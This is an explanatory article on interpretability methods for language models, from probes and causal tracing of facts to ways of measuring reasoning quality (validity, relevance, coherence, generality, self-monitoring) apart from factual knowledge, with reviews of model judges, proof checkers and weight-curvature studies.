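# Interpretability tools for reasoning quality in language models, as distinct from factual content

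## Why interpretability tools were built around facts

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns an input into an output, using the numbers the network computes on the way. Much of the best-known work on language models is about where a model stores facts, such as which city a landmark is in. A smaller and newer body of work is about reasoning quality, which is how well a model gets from its starting information to a conclusion, regardless of whether either is true. For example, a model working out a company's age can get the subtraction right or wrong whether or not it has the correct founding year.

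Researchers have tried most tools for studying reasoning quality on small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and mostly on mathematics and logic. The tools largely come from earlier work on simpler targets, especially facts, and keep some of its assumptions.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the basic training task is also to predict the next token, given the start of a passage from a large collection of text. To produce a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software usually picks tokens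 partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies.

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a forward pass as a series of additions. The network keeps a list of numbers for each input token, and every layer adds something to each list. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest comes from a feed-forward block (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, or hidden states. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights,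 which are fixed after training.

A trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A reasoning model is one trained to write long traces, typically by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The written tokens go back into the network as input, so the model can use earlier results in later steps. However, the trace is text, not a record of the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that current traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". It also reports that about 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on the trace for interpretability.

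### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, saves the activations at one layer, trains the classifier to distinguish the two groups, and tests its accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, which Ferrando and colleagues call a fundamental problem with the method. The classifier may also have learned the task itself, relying little on information the model had already extracted. One check is to train a second probe on scrambled labels and measure how much less accurate it is.

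Steering helps test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. A simple probe separates two classes with a flat boundary, and the direction at right angles to that boundary may be how the model represents the property. A researcher can add a multiple of this direction, called a steering vector, to the activations during a forward pass and observe what the model writes. For sentiment, shifting the activations toward the opposite sentiment is enough to make the model generate text with that sentiment. Researchers can also find steering vectors without a probe by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another.

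In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activations at a chosen place from one run into the other, lets the network compute the rest, and measures how much the output changes. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, copying the output of one feed-forward block changes the predicted word from "Italy" to "France". Patching provides causal evidence, which a probe cannot. However, overwriting activations with zeros or noise can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Later parts of the network also sometimes compensate for the change, which hides the role of the part the researcher altered.

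The next tools deal with a different difficulty, that activations are hard to read. Researchers have often found single neurons that respond to unrelated things, and one explanation is that a model packs in more concepts than it has dimensions to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a very large stock, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In its standard form, training minimizes this sum:

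loss = ‖z − SAE(z)‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

Here z is the original activations, SAE(z) is the reconstruction, and h(z) is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes heavy use of features, with α setting the balance. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Reconstruction errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations in one set of measurements, and they disturb the model's predictions far more than random noise does.

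A sparse autoencoder rewrites one state of the network. A transcoder uses the same sparse format but takes the input of a layer's feed-forward block and imitates the output, so it can stand in for the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders to replace all the feed-forward blocks of a model at once. Their largest version for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy ones. They therefore added correction terms for each prompt they studied, which made the substitute's output match exactly. Matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they also disturbed features and checked whether the original model responded as the substitute predicted. It generally did, with some deviations.

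Transcoders let researchers draw an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output in one forward pass. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the test model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features for each word's first letter, and meet at features that promote "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the software release, describes the graphs as able to "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps, which seems about right.

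### Tracing the Space Needle

The best-known use of activation patching on facts is causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways to find where it stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

1. In the clean run, the model gets the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right continuation is "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
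2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times the normal spread of those numbers, and the model will probably now get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a single clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the network continue from there.

They repeat the restored run for each token and layer. The score of a hidden state is the amount of probability it brings back:

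effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a later run of the procedure on a nearly identical prompt. The noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, leaving nearly all of it to be restored.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The new finding was the effect at the subject's name, well before the model has to answer. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward blocks, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

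Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The subject is the key, its remembered properties are the value, and attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. To test this, they built an editing method, ROME, which alters one weight matrix in one middle layer so that the key for the Space Needle returns, say, Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence for the lookup-table theory. Meng and colleagues gave more importance to whether an edit carried over to rewordings and left other facts unchanged. They did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

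Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted where editing a fact would succeed. This was evidence against the obvious assumption that tracing finds where a fact is stored and that editing works because it changes the weights there. For each of 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

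Average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. They concluded that where information travels during a forward pass and where to intervene are separate questions, and that it was a mistake to treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

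*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, June 2026) further complicated the account of where models store facts. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers looked for a minimal set of layers, one from which they could remove nothing without losing the answer "German". They replaced the activations in layers outside the set with those from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to retrieve the fact.

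They ran this on 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with about eight billion parameters. The minimal set averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen3, including the layer that converts tokens into numbers. The sets skipped at least one layer 33.1% of the time in Llama and 78.6% of the time in Qwen3. For roughly four facts in five, a second search found a different set of layers that also produced the answer, usually one that had more layers and extended deeper into the model.

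Hochman and colleagues call the common view, that a fact sits in specific feed-forward layers, "simplistic and misleading". To explain the editing puzzle, they suggest that recall may take several necessary stages, so an edit to any of them can succeed. Their search was greedy, not exhaustive, so it may have missed some routes. It is also unclear whether a model uses the backup routes in normal operation or only when an experimenter blocks the main one. Still, four years after the Space Needle experiment, asking where a model stores a fact has turned out to be a poorly posed question, even though facts are about the simplest kind of knowledge a model has.

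### What facts made easy

Causal tracing was possible because facts of this type are convenient to study. The answer is one token that the model computes in one forward pass, everyone agrees on what it should be, and it is easy to write a second prompt that differs in a single item. These features come from the task's format more than its subject matter. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier circuit studies of tasks that don't involve world knowledge, such as deciding which of two numbers is greater, and those tasks have the same format, unlike long written reasoning.

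A one-token answer gives the experimenter a single probability to track. Reasoning traces are much longer. When Bogdan and colleagues collected traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard mathematics problems, the average response ran to 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A researcher could still study only the token that states the final answer, but the model has normally worked out the result by then, so a map of the computation behind that token would probably show the model copying the result from a few lines earlier.

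Methods that analyze a single forward pass fail on reasoning traces for a more technical reason. Each token in a trace comes from its own pass, and a random draw picks the token before the next pass begins. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying one trace is therefore inadequate, because a reasoning model defines a distribution of traces for a prompt and a single trace is one sample from it. Slides for the same project (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) list serial depth, randomness, discreteness and non-differentiability among the difficulties. Non-differentiability matters because many attribution methods use calculus to estimate how the output would shift if an activation changed very slightly. This works inside a forward pass but not where the software picks a token, since a tiny change in the probabilities either changes the pick or leaves it exactly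 as it was.

Reasoning is harder to label than facts. The dataset behind the fact-editing work supplies the right completion for every prompt, so labeling is trivial. Labeling a reasoning step means judging it against a norm, and many different traces can meet that norm. One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A solver can multiply five digits by four bits each to get 20, then subtract one because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The solver can also convert the number to decimal, get 419,430, take the base-2 logarithm, round down and add one. Both methods are valid and give 19, so a tool can't look for a single correct sequence of steps. A bad method can also give 19 by luck. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), which presents a tool for visualizing traces, describes measuring reasoning quality as an open challenge and calls for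 metrics of the coherence and validity of individual steps.

Matched pairs are the least visible of these conveniences, but patching depends on them. The Merkel and Gates prompts have the same number of tokens, with the name in the same position, so each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Even for short tasks, Ferrando and colleagues consider the effort of designing such prompts a serious drawback of the approach. In a reasoning trace, the correspondence breaks down almost immediately. When a researcher changes one sentence, the model may write a continuation with different wording and a different length, or restate the deleted idea later. Bogdan and colleagues get around this by resampling. They regenerate the rest of the trace many times from a chosen sentence and compare groups of runs instead of a pair.

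Researchers can still run a probe on a trace, or steer a model while it writes one, because activations exist at each of those 4,208 tokens. But it is hard to know what to train the probe to predict and what change in the output would count as a success.

Some researchers have responded to these mismatches by proposing larger units of study. Bogdan and colleagues write that traditional methods "often focus on a single forward pass of the model", which they consider too fine-grained for models that take in their own output. They propose studying sentences instead. In a post about the paper, Bogdan and Macar defend this choice by comparing sentences to the intermediate states that interpretability researchers examine inside a network. The slides for *Thought Branches* draw a similar analogy: "CoT is to a reasoning model as activations are to a forward pass". *Global CoT Analysis*, a post on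 finding patterns across many traces, similarly argues that the field has concentrated on the smallest scale of model behavior and explored higher-level properties less. It groups similar fragments from different traces, so its unit is larger than a single sentence.

The agenda seems right but incomplete, because most of it is about the scale of analysis. Moving from tokens to sentences lets researchers ask which parts of a trace influenced the answer, but it doesn't give them a standard for judging whether the reasoning is good. A tool that finds influential sentences will pick out a sentence that decided the answer even if that sentence is a mistake.

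## What reasoning quality consists of

A model's reasoning can go wrong in several ways, and a tool that detects one may miss the others. There is no standard list of these ways, and *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues, 2025) found little consensus within or across neuroscience, philosophy and AI on what reasoning is or how to divide it up. Five properties cover most of what people mean by good reasoning: each step is valid, each step is relevant to the goal, the whole is coherent, the method is general, and the reasoner monitors itself. The truth of the premises is a matter of factual content, but it has to be on the list too, because a tool that can't distinguish it from the other five isn't measuring reasoning.

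### The properties one at a time

In the earlier example of a company's age, a model writes that the company started in 1987, that 2026 − 1987 = 39, and that the company therefore turns 39 in 2026.

The premise is true if the company started in 1987, but the subtraction is valid either way, because 39 follows from the two numbers. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset built around this difference. It contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 chains of thought, which three language models wrote in answer to questions about sports, general knowledge and rough quantities. Annotators marked whether each step brings in knowledge about the world (an attribution step), draws an inference from earlier steps (a logical step), or does both. They counted an attribution step as correct if a Wikipedia passage supported it, and a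 logical step as correct if it followed from the earlier steps, assuming that any facts in those steps were right.

One example answers whether California or Texas has more people. It puts Texas at 39.53 million and California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct.

Annotators judged 87.5% of the logical steps correct but found full support for only 43.8% of the attribution steps. Of 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues checked, 21 were true. Support was usually missing because the passages were irrelevant or took extra knowledge to interpret. Even so, 77.3% of the chains had a step without full support, and only 18.5% had a logical error. A classifier trained to separate the good chains from the bad ones would therefore learn mostly about facts.

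A step is relevant if it deals with something the solution needs. A step saying that the company has offices in nine countries may be true, but it doesn't help to find the company's age. REVEAL is little use for studying relevance, since 98.6% of its steps were relevant and every automatic checker labeled all of them relevant. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of criteria for judging traces, uses a related category called utility, which is whether a step contributes to the right final answer. Some of the work it reviews checks this against a known solution. Other work estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step onward, which is a different standard, since a model can recover from a bad step.

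A reasoning trace is coherent when each step has what it needs from the steps before it and the steps behind the conclusion do not contradict one another. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a trace that says "Next, we add 42 to 16" without explaining where the 42 came from. Deleting a step from a correct trace makes the next step incoherent, though that step may still be valid because a reader could work out the missing part. How much a trace may skip is partly a matter of taste. Two groups of researchers who annotated the same science dataset disagreed about whether an explanation has to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

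Researchers define these terms differently, so a result about "coherence" in one paper may not apply to another. For example, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, call a step coherent if it logically follows from the preceding steps, which is close to what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity.

A method is general if it would work on new inputs. A model could find a company's age by subtracting only the last two digits of the years. In 2026, this gives 26 − 8 = 18 for a company that started in 2008, which is right, but 26 − 87 = −61 for one that started in 1987. Generality is a property of the method, not of a single trace, so testing it takes more than one problem. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning from memorization, where a model reproduces text it has seen, and from a looser kind of association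 that persists when the text is reworded. In their example, a model that has seen three school mathematics questions may have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. They also cite a question from the logical fallacies section of a widely used test, which asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Although the question is about logic, a model can answer it by recalling a definition.

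Self-monitoring means noticing errors and fitting confidence to the evidence. Hoveyda and colleagues call it meta-reasoning, and include recognizing missing information and detecting fallacies in one's own reasoning. In the company example, a model might write 49, notice the slip and correct it. It might also say that it is unsure about the founding year. A model's confidence fits the evidence if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Noticing errors and fitting confidence are separate skills, so a model could be good at catching slips but state every guess with equal confidence.

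There is some evidence that the distinctions matter in practice. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results to see whether systems good at judging one property are also good at judging another. On REVEAL, performance at judging factual support correlated only weakly with performance at judging logic. The clearest example is an 11-billion-parameter classifier trained to decide whether one text supports another. In tests by Jacovi and colleagues, it scored highest of six systems on whether a passage supports a step (88.4 out of 100) but lowest of five on whether a step follows from earlier ones (47.3). On a different benchmark, performance at spotting contradictions correlated closely with performance at spotting missing premises, so one tool might cover both validity and coherence, though one tool for both validity and truth looks much less promising.

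### Where the properties come apart

The Texas example is a valid inference from a false premise. An invalid inference from true premises to a true conclusion is harder to spot. For example, some European countries are monarchies, and Spain is a European country, so Spain is a monarchy. All three statements are true, so a fact checker would pass them, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the same argument would also show that France is a monarchy.

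A wrong step can also lead to a right answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier cite an analysis of olympiad-level mathematics in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an error in the reasoning. Labeling traces as good or bad by their final answers would therefore mislabel many of them.

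Do and colleagues studied model-written solutions to grade-school math problems, in which mathematics teachers had labeled every step for relevance and coherence. Among the solutions with at least one invalid step, those that were relevant and coherent throughout reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. This suggests that relevance and coherence provide information that correctness alone does not. However, the sample had only about 50 flawed solutions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

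Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, and Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics handle this badly. The mistaken step is invalid, and its retraction contradicts an earlier sentence and may look irrelevant to the answer, so the trace loses points for what is arguably good behavior. It helps to assess the properties separately. The step was invalid, but the correction is evidence of self-monitoring, and the argument that finally supports the conclusion may be valid. A tool would need to identify which steps the model has abandoned.

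REVEAL leaves the correctness of any logical step undefined if it follows an incorrect one. This is workable for chains that average 3.4 steps, but in the much longer traces of reasoning models, one early error could leave nearly all the logical steps unlabeled.

A trace can be sound without having produced the answer, and this is the case that matters most for interpretability. A model might recall the answer to a well-known problem from its training data and then write out a correct derivation. Every step could be valid, relevant and coherent, yet the trace would be no evidence that the model can solve such problems. Nwadike and colleagues therefore treat validity as a separate target from faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects what the model relied on. (Lee and Hockenmaier warn that many papers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and earlier steps.) Grading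 the text, however carefully, cannot show whether the trace produced the answer. This is the best argument for examining activations, since a reader can judge the quality of the written argument just by reading it.

### Proof checkers

Researchers need reliably labeled examples to build a detector for any of these properties. For validity, the most reliable labels come from proof checkers such as Lean, which are programs that accept a proof written in a formal language only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such mechanical checks wherever possible. Simpler versions include redoing the arithmetic in a solution, testing an answer against a puzzle's constraints, and replaying the calls an AI agent made to other software.

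In formalized mathematics, AI systems now prove major theorems, and a proof checker settles whether a proof is valid, however long or strange. But it checks only the finished proof. It accepts a valid proof whether the model saw the whole argument at once, made hundreds of failed attempts first, or produced a trace full of errors along the way. It also accepts steps that are valid but useless, so it doesn't test relevance. And someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

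Formal proofs are also expensive to prepare. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) note in *QEDBENCH* that the cost of annotation limits the size of formal datasets. Most arguments outside mathematics have no formal version. Proof checkers are therefore an excellent source of labels for one property of mathematical arguments, but a tool trained on those labels would need a separate test before anyone used it elsewhere.

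### Human labels

The usual alternative is to ask people to judge the reasoning. Five annotators labeled most of the steps in REVEAL, and their agreement was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues reasonably set aside the 18% of chains that had a step on which fewer than three annotators agreed, but the main test set therefore leaves out the most disputed cases. Among the disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit and 31% involved an unclear reference.

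Graders agree more when the problem is closed and the marking scheme is detailed. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second expert regraded 50 high-school mathematics answers. The two graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. Agreement was less consistent in *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level graph theory proofs. Agreement between two experts was 0.77 on one set of answers and 0.48 on another, partly because they set different boundaries for partial credit. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

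Expert labeling also takes a lot of time. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports over 500 hours of human labor. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the same dataset, describes it as 200 model-written proofs for 80 competition problems, with a right-or-wrong label for every step.

### Model judges

Because of the cost, many researchers use a model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade text. Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven of them on more than 1,300 model-written proofs for university-level problems. Their 48 human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The most reliable judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. The totals were similar only because it also rejected some proofs that the experts had passed. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

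A researcher could not correct the judges' scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors vary between fields. Several judges scored proofs too high in combinatorics and too low in complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that leave out obvious steps. Two judges gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. A stricter marking scheme barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts.

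*When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that the model grader often identified students' mistakes correctly but penalized them more severely than the teaching assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. Human annotators also disagree about when a skipped step makes reasoning incoherent, but here the model applied its own threshold instead of the course's.

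A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the text. All four judges that Mao and colleagues tested did worse on student answers than on model-written ones, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of student answers and 12.8% of model-written ones. The 12.8% figure is the relevant one for grading a model's traces, and it is still high for a source of ground truth. In law, *BenGER* found the reverse for its main judge, whose scores for the correctness of the result correlated less with human scores on model-written solutions (0.62) than on human-written ones (0.76).

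Judges may also be biased by hindsight. Do and colleagues suspected that when a judge sees a whole solution, the later steps influence how it scores the earlier ones, so they had judges score each step from only the question and the preceding steps. On grade-school problems, this raised accuracy at labeling steps correct or incorrect from 59% to 86% for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, and from 90% to 93% for GPT-4o. For relevance and coherence, the properties they cared most about, the change was small and sometimes negative.

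Dedicated step checkers have trouble with harder material. One scored 78.3 at finding errors on an older benchmark but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. These systems all predate the strongest current models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

The marking schemes can also mix up the properties. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a judge rates each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. The factuality score is meant to drop for false statements and for unsupported assumptions, but unsupported assumptions are at least partly a fault in the reasoning. A probe trained on scores like these may pick up the judge's biases, such as a preference for neat typesetting, along with the property. Nwadike and colleagues accept such judging where no mechanical check exists, provided researchers treat it as weaker evidence.

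### Open-ended reasoning

Suppose someone asks why a company's sales fell last year. The company raised its prices in March, and a competitor opened nearby in April. Answering requires what Hoveyda and colleagues call abductive reasoning, which means finding the best conclusion without all the information needed for an objectively correct answer. People mostly reason this way when they weigh evidence or compare explanations, and it is the hardest kind of reasoning to evaluate.

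Strict validity doesn't help assess this kind of argument, because the conclusion always goes beyond the evidence. The evidence may support blaming the price rise well or poorly, but it never proves that the price rise was the cause. The final answer doesn't help much either, since careful reasoning can lead to the wrong explanation, and often nobody finds out which explanation was right. Checking one step at a time can miss the worst fault, which is often an omission. A trace that never mentions the competitor could consist entirely of true and sensible sentences. When experts disagree about how much a piece of evidence should count, more careful labeling may not resolve the disagreement.

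The lack of a way to check answers also affects how well models perform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes similar results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's researchers judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

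Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that this kind of argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and calls verifiability a matter of degree. The two views are partly compatible, because AI can improve at both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. Neither provides the large set of open-ended arguments with trustworthy labels that interpretability researchers need. Todd mentions a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and collections like that may be the most practical place to start.

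### Requirements for a tool

Each property requires a different target inside the model and a different outside check. Some checks are easy to set up. Lee and Hockenmaier note that shuffling the steps of a good trace makes it incoherent, and Nwadike and colleagues cite work that replaces a fixed set of test problems with many controlled variants.

| Property | What a tool would have to detect | What could confirm it |
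|---|---|---|
| Truth of the premises | Whether the model treats a statement as true, apart from what it infers from it | Reliable sources, or the text of the problem |
| Validity of a step | Whether the step follows from earlier ones, even if the premises are false or the conclusion is implausible | Proof checkers and recalculation; elsewhere, expert labels for each step |
| Relevance to the goal | Whether the solution needs the step | Removing the step and checking whether the argument still works; expert labels |
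| Coherence of the whole | Whether each step has what it needs, and whether the steps behind the conclusion are consistent | Traces with steps shuffled or removed; human labels with an agreed rule on what a trace may skip |
| Generality | Whether the model is using a method that would work on new inputs | Accuracy on many variants of a problem, including some on which likely shortcuts fail |
| Self-monitoring | Whether the model's internal state changes when it makes an error or lacks evidence, even if it writes nothing about it | Errors planted in a trace; a comparison of confidence with accuracy over many answers |

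## Whether models keep reasoning apart from stored knowledge

A tool can measure reasoning separately from knowledge only if the model uses different internal processes to reason and to recall facts. Suppose the same weights and activations produced both "the company started in 1987" and "2026 − 1987 = 39". The score from a detector trained to spot correct subtraction would then partly depend on how well the model knows the company.

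The case for a separation has three premises: models learn reasoning and facts from different training documents, use different weights for them, and represent them in different directions or layers of the activations. Each could be true without the others. For example, a model could learn subtraction from textbooks and founding years from news stories and still store both in the same weights. The evidence is fairly good for documents, surprising for weights and rather weak for activations.

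### Different training documents

To find out what a model learned from a document, a researcher could remove it from the training data, train the model again and see how the answers change. This is far too expensive for a large model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

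influence of document x = −∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on the document, or how badly it predicts the text. ∇ stands for a gradient, which gives the change in a quantity for a tiny change in each weight, and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the weights would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by the other gradient turns that shift into a change in the log-probability of the model's answer. H has too many entries to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it, and they considered only the weights in the feed-forward blocks.

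Even so, scoring the full training set for one question would have taken about as much computation as training the model. The researchers instead scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions for each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Forty questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other 40 required worked solutions to simple mathematics problems: two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and slopes of lines for both.

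Documents that made the solution to one slope problem more likely tended to do the same for slope problems with different numbers. More generally, document scores correlated between problems of the same type, but mostly not between problems of different types or between factual questions. The influential documents included a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and a multiple-choice question about the same formula. Documents showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

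With the smaller model, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure, the figures were 30% and zero. Missing mathematics in the sample does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents outside the top 500 contained the answer to at least one step but had little influence.

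The correlation between the slope questions does not seem to come mainly from their similar wording. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared, although some of it did seem to come from the format of the written steps. A more serious worry is that the sample may have missed rare documents that the models use to solve these problems, which would reverse the conclusion. That seems unlikely for problems as easy as (7 − 4) × 7, and the slope documents are what one would expect a model to learn slopes from.

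Documents that influenced how the model handled one type of problem mostly did not influence how it handled another in the same way, so the finding is evidence for a collection of procedures more than for a general ability to reason. It doesn't show where in the network those procedures are stored.

### Different weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used a similar approximation of curvature to sort a model's weights. Their method describes the weights as a whole, unlike causal tracing, which follows one fact through one forward pass.

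A direction in weight space has high curvature if the loss rises sharply when the weights move along it. Memorizing a single passage creates directions that strongly affect the loss on that passage but hardly affect it on anything else, so they look almost flat when averaged over a lot of text. A mechanism that the model uses on many inputs has a moderate effect on all of them, so it keeps its curvature in the average. The flat directions should therefore contain most of what the model uses only rarely.

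1. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. At each weight matrix in the feed-forward blocks, they recorded the activations a that entered it and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. They averaged these into two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ], and computed the eigenvectors of each, which are the main directions along which activations and gradients vary. Each pair of directions, one from A and one from G, defines a component of the weight matrix. The product of the two eigenvalues estimates the component's curvature.
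3. They ranked the components by curvature and kept the highest ones until these made up 60% of the total. They set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers.
4. They tested the edited model without training it further.

To test recitation, the researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of a passage it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also used famous quotations and standard benchmarks of facts, mathematics and logic.

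| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| The TriviaQA questions with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
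| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | 54.0 | 52.0 |

After the edit, recitation almost vanished and recall of facts fell, as the theory predicts. But arithmetic performance fell by a larger share than factual recall, while most of the logic tasks barely changed. In this model, the edit affected arithmetic more like factual recall than like logic, although most people would class arithmetic and logic together as reasoning.

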